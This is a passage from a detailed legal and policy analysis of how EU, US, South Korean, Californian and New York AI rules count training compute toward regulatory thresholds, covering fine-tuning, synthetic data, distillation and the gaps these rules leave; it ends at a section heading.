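If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit. For an original model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For any other model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

These fallback values can be much stricter than the main test. For example, Thomson Reuters built a model on Qwen with 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP of additional training. Under the main test, Thomson Reuters is not a provider as long as Alibaba used at least 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train Qwen. If Thomson Reuters could not estimate Alibaba's figure, and Qwen did not have systemic risk, the additional training would be about 14 times the fallback limit. A modifier therefore has good reason to look for the information needed to estimate the original model's training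 compute. Anyone with a model's weights can count its parameters, but the number of training tokens is harder to find if the developer has not published it.

The Commission based the one-third figure on its expectation that this much training will change a model significantly, but it cites no measurements. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one. They propose measuring the change in behaviour. An evaluator would score both versions in four broad areas of ability and add up the differences, ignoring whether each was a gain or a loss. A total above a limit set by policymakers would indicate a new model. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard compute as a cheaper substitute for such tests, but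 say experiments are needed to show how well it predicts changes in behaviour.

Compute is a particularly poor measure of a modification's significance when a small amount of training has a large effect. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) gives the example of fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. It also warns that developers could stop fine-tuning just below a compute threshold.

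### Who controls the weights

Many customers fine-tune a model without having a copy of it. They send training data through an API, a connection between their software and the provider's, and the provider runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. The Commission says in a footnote that whether the provider or the customer is modifying the model here depends on the circumstances, and that control over the weights may be an important factor.

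If the provider counts as the modifier, the one-third test does not apply, and the training becomes part of the provider's own model lifecycle. Suppose a provider's model took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a thousand customers each fine-tune it with 10^21 FLOP. On a literal reading of paragraph 23, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, although no customer's version took more than about 9.5 × 10^24 to train. The Commission probably did not intend this, but the guidelines do not rule it out.

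### A model above the threshold with no responsible provider

Suppose firm A releases a general-purpose model in the EU after training it with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Firm B, which is unrelated to A, downloads the weights, trains them with another 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and sells the modified model under its own name. To set aside the issue of synthetic data, assume all these operations directly contributed to updating the weights.

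Firm A has the ordinary duties of a provider, with some exemptions if it released the model under a free and open-source licence. It does not have to notify the Commission, because its total is below 10^25. B's training does not count towards A's total, because B was not working for A.

Firm B used about 32% as much compute as A, just under a third, so by the Commission's criterion B is not a provider and has none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

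Yet the modified model's training compute totals 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, because both B's training and the training behind the reused weights count. The model therefore seems to meet the condition for presuming high-impact capabilities. But the resulting duties fall on providers, and neither A nor B is the provider of this version. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a broader form of this problem, in which the lack of a clear definition of an AI model makes it uncertain whether some modified models are regulated at all.

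The AI Office's earlier proposal would have closed this gap. It would have presumed B to be the provider of a model with systemic risk if B knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, A's compute, and A's and B's compute together exceeded 10^25. The AI Office reasoned that A's model would not have undergone a systemic-risk assessment, so nobody would have assessed the risks of B's version. That is still true under the final guidelines, but the Commission dropped this presumption without explaining why. The one-third test also changed. The AI Office had proposed a third of the legal thresholds, while the final guidelines use a third of the original model's compute, though Orrick describes the test as unchanged from the consultation.

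If B uses 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP instead, it passes the one-third mark and becomes a provider. Its model's total, which includes A's training, is 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines do not discuss this case, but the natural reading is that B must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties. The extra 2 × 10^23 FLOP that takes B from no duties to the full set is less than 2% of the total, well within the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows for estimates.

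Suppose a third company, C, trains B's model with another 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.58 × 10^25. C's addition is just under a third of the compute behind B's model but 43% of the compute behind A's. The guidelines do not specify which of the two is the "original model" when B is not a provider.

The Commission could still decide that B is a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. If B's training greatly increased the model's capabilities or its systemic risk, the Commission could find a significant change at 32%. B could cite the Commission's *General FAQ*, according to which modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute, but the FAQ is no more binding than the guidelines. The Commission can also designate a model as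 having systemic risk regardless of its compute, but would still have to establish who the provider is.

The AI Office would first have to learn that B's model exists. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. A company that concludes it is not a provider has no duty to notify anyone, and it may never receive such a request.

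## The US executive order, the US export rule and South Korea's decree

The United States adopted a compute threshold before the European Union finalized its AI Act, and gave far less detail about what to count. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on any model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

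Because the order mentioned integers, developers could not leave out arithmetic that chips do with whole numbers. But the order did not specify most of what to count. "Trained using" certainly covers pretraining, and it most naturally covers a developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning too. A developer could have argued for or against counting the compute used to generate rollouts, generate synthetic data or run a teacher model, since these produce training material without changing any weights. The order also did not settle whether a company that fine-tuned somebody else's model had to add the compute from the original pretraining, or whether small amounts of fine-tuning mattered at all.

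The figure was a stopgap. The order told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting, and 10^26 applied until it did.

### The proposed reporting rule

In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to notify it each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months (Federal Register, 2024). The bureau defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. Chips can multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, and the rule would have counted this as two operations.

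Later training was therefore within the rule, but the definition made it less clear whether to add the stages together. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. If the whole sequence is one process, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the developer must notify the bureau. If each stage is a separate run, neither exceeds the threshold. The order's wording concerned the model, not the run, which favours adding the stages. The proposal may therefore have narrowed the count by accident.

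The bureau did not mention synthetic data or teacher models. A model is not being trained when it generates data for another model, so generation probably fell outside the definition unless it was a step in reinforcement learning. Training a teacher would have been a separate run, so a company that used 2 × 10^26 operations to train one would have had to report it even if it never released the teacher. The government would have known about the largest model in a chain of distillation but not about the students, which is reasonable for a rule meant to collect information.

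The proposal did not become law. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed it as unfinished in November 2024. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Order 14148. Order 14409, issued in 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 order expands voluntary oversight without introducing formal licensing.

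In January 2024, while the first order was in force, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. It treats survey answers as confidential, so the way these companies counted their operations set no public precedent.

### What the export rule counted

Five days before the revocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a much more detailed counting rule. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models. It also covered some models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. The control, numbered 4E091, applied to the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

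The count included pretraining and "any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning", but not collecting and curating training data. In its worked example, the bureau derived the standard formula of 6 operations per parameter for each piece of training data. Developers had to use this method "regardless of the implementation", which suggests that the count excluded the operations used to recompute activations.

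Technical Note 3 covered synthetic data. If more than 10% of a model's operations involved training on unpublished data from a single generating model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model too. The European guidelines exempt the operations used to train the generating model.

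Suppose a student model takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and its teacher took 8 × 10^25. If 8% of the student's operations involve the teacher's unpublished data, the count is 3 × 10^25. Now suppose the share is 12%, and generating the data took 3 × 10^24 operations. The count is 3.3 × 10^25 if the teacher's weights are public and 1.13 × 10^26 if they are private, and the student needs a licence only in the last case.

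The bureau did not explain why it matters so much whether the teacher's weights are published, but the distinction suits an export control. If anyone can download the teacher, a hostile government can distil it itself, so restricting exports of the student achieves little. This reasoning would not apply to a safety law, because publishing the teacher's weights does not make the student any safer.

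Counting all of a teacher's training could also catch very weak models. A small student trained with 10^24 operations, mostly on the private output of a teacher that took 2 × 10^26, would have counted as a model trained with more than 2 × 10^26. The bureau intended to exempt closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the exemption as written compares operation counts, and this student's count includes the teacher's training. On a literal reading, the exemption would not have covered it.

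The 10% condition would have missed the kind of distillation that companies complain about most. A developer who pretrains on ordinary text and uses a rival's answers only for fine-tuning would normally stay far below 10%. Anthropic says MiniMax took more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Even at 10,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total about 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 15.6 trillion used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

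A developer could not avoid the condition by using several checkpoints or fine-tuned versions of one teacher, because the bureau treated them as a single model. The bureau was less clear about unrelated teachers. If two private models each supply the data for 6% of a student's operations, neither passes 10% alone. But under the note, when "multiple models" generated the data for more than 10%, only the training of the most heavily trained one counts. This could mean that the two shares are added together, so the more heavily trained teacher counts, or it could limit the total when each teacher passes 10% separately.

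The note prevented double counting. In the bureau's example, model A is used to train B and C, which are both used to train D, and A's training operations are counted once in D's total. The example also implies that a model's count includes the training of its teacher's teacher. The rule against double counting also helps with reinforcement learning, where an earlier checkpoint of the model generates the rollouts. If rollouts account for more than 10% of the training operations, the operations used to generate them count, but the model's pretraining is not counted a second time.

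It is less clear whether the developer had to count the compute used to generate discarded samples. The developer had to count the operations used to generate "the data", which seems to mean the data used in training, and choosing the best samples might qualify as curation. A developer who generated 100 answers and kept 10 could have argued for counting only the 10, whereas the European guidelines require counting all 100.

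### Published weights and a moving threshold

The bureau excluded models with published weights from the control. It also exempted models built on published weights, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a reference figure, whichever was higher. The reference figure is "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", but the control has two notes with that number. One defines training operations in general, and the other concerns the best published model. Which note applies matters only if the reference figure is above 10^26, because 25% of any smaller figure is less than 2.5 × 10^25.

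Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but the company can keep its new weights private and export them without a licence because its own training does not exceed the rule's fixed limit. The regulation's text and the bureau's preamble gave different limits, 2.5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 respectively, so the result for a company that added 2.2 × 10^25 would have depended on which applied. The text of a regulation normally prevails over its preamble, so 2.5 × 10^25 is the better reading. Either way, a company could check its own training against the fixed limit without knowing how much compute the original developer had used. The European one-third test allows this only when the original figure is unavailable.

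The exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one meant that 10^26 was only a minimum. The actual threshold was the number of operations needed to match the best published model on widely used tests, using the most efficient published methods. If somebody released an open model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with fewer operations became exempt. Better training methods could not lower the threshold afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security let exporters classify their own models, using official guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask the bureau for a classification.

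Exporters never had to comply with the export rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It promised a replacement, but seems not to have issued one for the control on model weights by late 2026. Order 14409 takes a different, voluntary approach.

### South Korea's cumulative computation

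South Korea's AI Basic Act, like the European law, uses the word "cumulative". Its safety duties depend on the 누적 연산량, or "cumulative amount of computation", used for training. The Act leaves the threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, and it took effect with the Act the next day.

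A system that reaches the compute threshold falls under the safety duties only if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and has a broad impact, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Its operator must then identify, assess and reduce its risks and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

"Cumulative" implies that a developer adds up the compute from several stages of training, but it leaves unclear whether to include compute used for synthetic data or a teacher model. The European Union uses the same word and needed a recital and an annex to make its meaning usable. The Korean threshold also applies to AI systems, while the European one applies to models. A system can contain several models, such as one that answers questions and another that checks the answers. Adding their compute together would give a larger total than the European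 method.

The ministry's guidelines addressed how to count training compute. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), a Seoul law firm's summary of the September 2025 drafts, reports that they covered when to assess cumulative computation, which components to include and how to calculate the total. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes three permitted methods: a theoretical estimate, an empirical or statistical one, and a calculation from hardware logs. Neither firm lists the components, so a foreign developer relying on these summaries would not have known what to include.

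The guidelines are not binding, but the ministry intends them to shape how companies comply. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* dates the final version to 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), published five days later, still told clients to expect more detail on high-performance AI in forthcoming guidelines.

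Korean officials said in September 2025 that no domestic or foreign model yet met the criteria, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. This is hard to check because few developers publish their compute, and because the answer could depend on what the officials counted as compute or on the two further conditions.

### Who decides, and when

When a law sets a threshold but no counting rule, the developer first decides what to count, usually in private. Under the rule proposed in 2024, the bureau would have sent its detailed questions only after a company had notified it of a run. A company that left out its rollouts and arrived at 9 × 10^25, below the threshold, would have had nothing to report, so the bureau would not have examined its count.

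Courts could eventually settle what the words mean, but only once there is a dispute, and one is unlikely to arise in South Korea soon. The government is generally deferring fines for at least a year, and Bae, Kim & Lee put the maximum at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. That is a small fine for a company that can afford 10^26 operations and misreads the rule. A legislature can also clarify the meaning, as California's did by expressly listing the later training that counts.

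Developers fix most of their compute budget before pretraining, so they want to know by then which duties will apply. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, warned in October 2025 that Korea's decree and some 400 pages of guidelines were unlikely to be final before December. Any developer whose model was already in training by then had to plan without the final versions.

A detailed rule does not always solve this problem. Under the export rule, a developer who used a rival's private model for more than 10% of its training needed to know how many operations the rival had used. Even a developer with perfect records could not have predicted the threshold that would apply when its model was finished, because the threshold moved depending on what other companies published in the meantime. Developers could ask the bureau for a classification, which was valuable for this reason,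 although it helped most once the model existed.

Cloud providers would have had an even harder task. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces a "red flag" that the bureau added for companies whose computing services help a foreign customer train a model covered by 4E091. Heim and Koessler had argued that a provider can check compute from the number of chips and the hours of use, without seeing the customer's data. That method works for the customer's own training compute, but not for a total that depends on where the training data came from, because the provider's records would look the same whether the customer trained on public web pages or on the output of a private teacher model.

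## California: from a separate fine-tuning threshold to one cumulative count

California's legislature has passed two bills with compute thresholds for the most advanced AI models. Senate Bill 1047 had one threshold for original training and another for fine-tuning. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which has a single threshold and a sentence on what counts towards it. The law has been in force since January 2026, and New York has adopted its wording.

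### Two thresholds in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have classed a model as a "covered model" if a developer trained it with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, at a cost of more than $100 million. A model would also have been covered if someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Developers would have had to calculate both costs from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

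The cost condition could have mattered more than the number of operations. According to Heim and Koessler's figures, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to reach $100 million. As computing became cheaper, the effective threshold in operations would have risen.

The fine-tuning threshold determined who was responsible for a modified model. Anyone who reached it became the developer of a new covered model and had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. Below the threshold, the modified model was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to consider the risks it might pose. Derivatives also included exact copies, copies changed in ways other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software.

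The fine-tuning threshold was a fixed number of operations. It equaled 30% of the training compute of an original model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the one-third criterion that the European Commission later adopted, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27.

Legislative staff doubted that an original developer could be held responsible for so much fine-tuning by others. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that June, cites a leaked figure of 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4. It compares this with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Nearly a third of GPT-4's training would be about 4 trillion tokens, some 20 million times as many as in those examples. The committee responded by letting the agency revise the threshold from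 2027.

The final bill also appears to contain a drafting mistake. A fine-tuned copy below 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under the literal text, a cheap fine-tune that removed a model's safeguards created neither a new covered model nor a derivative, unless someone also combined the result with other software. On Heim and Koessler's figures, $10 million pays for about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, so the category would have covered only fine-tuning between that amount and 3 × 10^25. If prices had fallen by slightly more than half, it would have covered no fine-tuning.

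The two tests also left a gap, because the second applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Suppose a company downloaded a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and added 5 × 10^25 of its own. The total is 1.4 × 10^26, but the bill did not specify whether somebody else's pretraining counted towards the first test. It also did not specify whether developers had to add their own fine-tuning to their own pretraining. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, assumed they did.

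### The counting sentence in SB 53

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which has three main definitions:

- A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.
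- A **frontier developer** is a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet that specification.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

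Under the counting sentence, the quantity of computing power "shall include computing for the original training run" and for later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer who uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model. Because computing power the developer intends to use also counts, a developer who plans both stages from the start is a frontier developer from the first day of pretraining.

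The sentence entered the bill in July 2025. Until then, the bill gave only a numerical threshold, as Executive Order 14110 did. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for that month's hearing, lists the sentence among "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". Legislators therefore probably thought that training already included post-training and wanted to make that explicit. The analysis also quotes advice from the governor's expert working group to watch for rapid changes in how developers allocate compute. That advice may have prompted the clarification.

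The analysis is a poor guide to what legislators intended on finer points. It describes the law's targets as developers with access to 10^26 operations per second, which confuses a total number of operations with a speed. Reaching that speed would take about 320 billion A100 chips.

### Synthetic data, teachers and material changes

In a statute, "shall include" normally introduces an incomplete list, so an operation missing from the list may still count if the developer used it to train the model.

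Generating rollouts almost certainly counts, because it is a step in reinforcement learning and the sentence covers computing "for" reinforcement learning, not just the operations that update the weights. The same reasoning applies to rollouts the developer discards.

Generating synthetic data for pretraining or fine-tuning is a harder case, but the computing it uses probably does not count. Everything on the list is either a training run or a change to a model, and generating data does not change a model. Courts often limit a general phrase such as "other material modifications" to things like the specific items before it. California's legislators also knew about the European law, whose recital names synthetic data generation, and they did not copy that part. Still, the state could argue that a developer who generates a trillion tokens to train on is using that computing for the training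 run, so a developer just below the threshold would be taking a risk by leaving it out.

The argument for leaving out a teacher's training compute is stronger. Distillation leaves the teacher unchanged, so the developer has not modified it, even though it may be a "preceding" model in the everyday sense. If the student starts from a trimmed copy of the teacher's weights, the developer has modified the teacher, and the original training run counts. It is unclear whether the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs counts, as it is for other synthetic data.

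Distilled models became easier to exclude from the law shortly before it passed. Under the July version, a developer with one model above 10^26 operations would have had to write a safety protocol for its foundation models and explain why it excluded any of them. This would have covered a small student model even if its own count was low. The September edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the exclusion of models below the threshold among the concessions to the bill's opponents. Developers now have to count operations for each model, and a company that trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations need not publish a transparency report for a student trained with 3 × 10^25.

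SB 53 does not define "material". The drafters seem to have regarded all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as material, since the law refers to "other material modifications". For anything else, the test could be the number of operations or the change in the model's capabilities or risks. The choice of test will seldom affect the total. For example, removing a model's safeguards is material if the test is risk, but it may take too few operations to matter in a count of 10^26. The meaning of "material" matters most for a large run that arguably is neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning, such as continued pretraining on new data. If such a run barely improved the model, the developer could argue that it was immaterial.

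A different phrase in the law, "substantially modified", determines when an updated frontier model needs a new transparency report. Large frontier developers must describe in their published plans how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified, so they largely set that test themselves, but they have no such discretion over the compute count. A company could add 5 × 10^25 operations to a model's total and still conclude, under its own published criteria, that the new version needs no new report.

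The word "preceding" helps with a problem that the European guidelines leave unresolved. It suggests that a modified model is a new model with its own training history. If a developer makes a coding version and a medical version from one base model, each version's count includes the base model's training and its own later training, but not the other version's.

### Pretraining by another company

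Suppose company A releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company B trains it with another 3 × 10^25. People disagreed about whether SB 53 applies to B before the final vote on the bill. The blog post *More on SB 53* concludes that a company has no duties if it only customises somebody else's model. A reader replied in the comments that the bill's sentence on counting compute includes the original training run, and asked why that would not apply to a company that fine-tunes the model.

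The reader and the blog post rely on different definitions. The reader is right that B's model is a frontier model. The words "the developer applies" limit whose modifications count, but nothing limits whose original training run counts, so the model's total is 1.2 × 10^26. The blog post is probably right that B is not a frontier developer, because a frontier developer is someone who "has used" the necessary computing power, and B did not use A's. A is not a frontier developer either, because the model it trained is below the threshold, so B's frontier model probably has no frontier developer.

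B's position is not completely safe. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, and the state could argue that these include the rule on counting the original run. However, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, describing the bill's targets as companies that have trained a model with 10^26 operations and are spending hundreds of millions of dollars. His statement only modestly supports the narrower reading, because it was evidently written for an earlier version of the bill.

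On the narrower reading, SB 53's single count is less strict than SB 1047 for companies that build on other companies' models. If A had used 2 × 10^26 operations, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 would have made B a developer under SB 1047, if that fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under SB 53, B has no duties as a frontier developer until its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, more than three times as much.

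The words "the developer applies" mean that the developer of an open model does not have to count fine-tuning done by others. The July amendment did not specify who made the modifications to a preceding model, so the original developer might have had to include that fine-tuning. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) omits these words, so a reader who relied on it could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning by others counts toward the original developer's total.

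The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked legislators to specify that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The enacted law contains no such sentence. Still, a frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and A does not deploy B's version, so the natural reading is that A does not have to publish one for it.

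### Affiliates count for revenue but perhaps not for compute

SB 53 adds together the revenues of affiliates for the $500 million test. Affiliates are people or companies that control one another, directly or indirectly, or are under common control. Without this rule, a rich company could avoid the stricter duties by training its models in a subsidiary with no revenue. The committee had introduced a revenue test, initially at $100 million, to spare small startups, and a subsidiary of a large company does not need that help.

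The law has no similar provision for compute. Suppose one subsidiary of a group with revenues of $10 billion pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then transfers it to another subsidiary, which uses 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model, but neither subsidiary has used 10^26 operations by itself. If neither is a frontier developer, neither can be a large frontier developer, whatever the group's revenue.

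The text gives this reading some support. Legislators mentioned affiliates in the revenue test but not in the compute test, which is in the preceding definition, and courts usually treat such a difference as deliberate. SB 1047 had defined a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which would have made this arrangement harder to defend. SB 53's definitions contain nothing similar.

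However, a parent company that plans and pays for the whole project arguably initiated the training and used all the computing power itself. Companies routinely train models on chips that a cloud provider owns and operates, and nobody treats the cloud provider as the developer. A court would probably apply the same logic to a parent that directs its subsidiaries, especially if the group had divided the work to avoid the law. The outcome is less certain when two affiliates work independently, for example when a group buys a smaller laboratory that continues training the group's existing model under its own management.

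Adding affiliates' compute together would not count a teacher model's training toward the student's total. Even if one company trains both models, the teacher's training is neither the student's original training run nor a modification of the student. To count the training of a teacher by an affiliate, California would need to change both its definition of a developer and its list of operations that count.

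### Who can change the count

Developers count their own training compute, and SB 53 does not require them to publish the total. A transparency report must include a model's release date, languages and intended uses but need not include its training compute, whereas a European notification must include an estimate. As under the federal reporting rule proposed in 2024, a developer whose count falls below the threshold does not have to file anything. The attorney general could sue a large developer that wrongly treated itself as exempt, but would first have to learn of the mistake. An employee might reveal it, since the law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents if they report violations.

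The attorney general cannot settle the open questions by regulation. Earlier versions of the bill would have let the office redefine which developers were covered, but the September amendments removed that power. Only the legislature can change the three definitions, though the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law that is consistent with the Act's purposes. The first three criteria favour counting only the operations that a developer runs itself, which excludes the training of another company's teacher model. They give much less reason to exclude a teacher that the developer trained,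 because it has the records for both models.

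## New York: a distillation clause enacted and then removed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. Its clause on distillation covered some AI models because of the model they had learned from. In March 2026 she signed an amendment that removed this clause and replaced the act's main definitions with California's.

### Two ways to qualify as a frontier model

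The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as signed in December, contains two definitions of a frontier model. The first covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covers models produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model that meets the first definition, at a compute cost above $5 million. On Heim and Koessler's figures, $5 million pays for about 7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fourteenth of 10^26.

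The Act defines knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger AI model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This is broader than distillation in the strict sense, since training the smaller model only on the larger model's finished text would qualify. But supervised learning means learning from examples of the right answer, so the definition probably excludes reinforcement learning in which the larger model only scores the smaller model's attempts.

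The Act does not specify how similar the capabilities must be, how to test them, or what "larger" means. If "larger" means having more parameters, a student as big as its teacher falls outside the clause, and outsiders rarely know how many parameters a closed model has. The Act also sets no minimum share of teacher data, such as the 10% in the federal export rule, so a few thousand of the teacher's answers could be enough if the student ended up with similar capabilities.

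Compute cost means the cost of the "final training run" at average cloud prices when training started. This excludes experiments and probably running the teacher. The definition is less clear for a student that a developer pretrains for $20 million and then fine-tunes on a teacher's answers for $1 million. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), a newsletter on state legislation, describes the $5 million threshold as money spent on distilling, which would exclude this student. But the statute refers to the compute cost of the model that distillation produced, so pretraining probably counts, bringing the cost to $21 million.

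### Who had duties under the Act

The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to publish a safety protocol, keep records of its tests and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

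Some critics of the distillation clause overlooked the $100 million requirement. In *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the law firm Burgher Gray says that a startup with $30 million in capital would need a full safety protocol if it spent $5 million on distillation. The startup's model could be a frontier model if it cost slightly more than $5 million, but a company with $30 million could not have spent $100 million on compute, so it would have had no duties.

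The $100 million total had no time limit, but it included only the final training runs of frontier models. *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, an industry campaign page by American Innovators Network, claims that it includes all of a company's research over its lifetime, so every startup would eventually reach it.

Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, said in *The RAISE Act*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that a company could become a large developer by training one model for $100 million, by distilling 20 models for $5 million each, or through any combination of the two.

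### How the clause differs from adding the teacher's compute

The federal export rule sometimes added a teacher model's training operations to the student's total, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends including teacher models in the count. New York's clause covered a student because of its teacher without adding anything to the student's count, even if the student's own training used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

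The table compares the two approaches, using Heim and Koessler's prices and assuming that each student has capabilities similar to its teacher's.

| Teacher's training | Student's training | Sum | Sum above 10^26? | Frontier model under New York's clause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^25 (about $7 million) | 2.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^24 (about $0.7 million) | 2.01 × 10^26 | Yes | No, the student cost too little |
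| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 (about $14 million) | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | No, the teacher is not a frontier model |

New York's clause was always narrower than a rule that adds all of the teacher's compute to the student's, because the teacher alone had to exceed 10^26 operations. The clause also covered only one generation of distillation, so a model distilled from a student was not a frontier model unless that student had itself used more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million.

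The clause avoided two problems with adding the teacher's training compute to the student's. A very weak student did not count as a frontier model merely because it had a very large teacher, since its capabilities had to be similar to the teacher's. The student's developer also did not need to know exactly how much compute the teacher took, only whether the teacher passed the two thresholds.

### A student made by the teacher's owner

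AI companies routinely distil their own largest models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gives the example of the Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper.

The clause affected such companies most directly. A company that trains a teacher for more than $100 million is already a large developer, so it would have had the full duties for any student that cost more than $5 million and had similar capabilities. It would also have had the records to work out whether a student qualified. To avoid those duties, it would mainly have had to argue that the student was noticeably weaker than the teacher.

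Earlier drafts were stricter. In the version the New York State Senate printed in March 2025, a distilled model was a frontier model whatever it cost, and the $5 million figure was part of the definition of a large developer. So a large laboratory would have had duties even for a distilled model that cost a few thousand dollars. The final version moved the figure into the distillation clause. A reader commenting on *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's guide to the bill, thought this change would protect a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models and whose intern cheaply distilled a frontier model. But the fund's specialised models would not have counted towards the $100 million threshold unless they were frontier models too, so the change mainly helped the large laboratories.

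### A student made from purchased outputs

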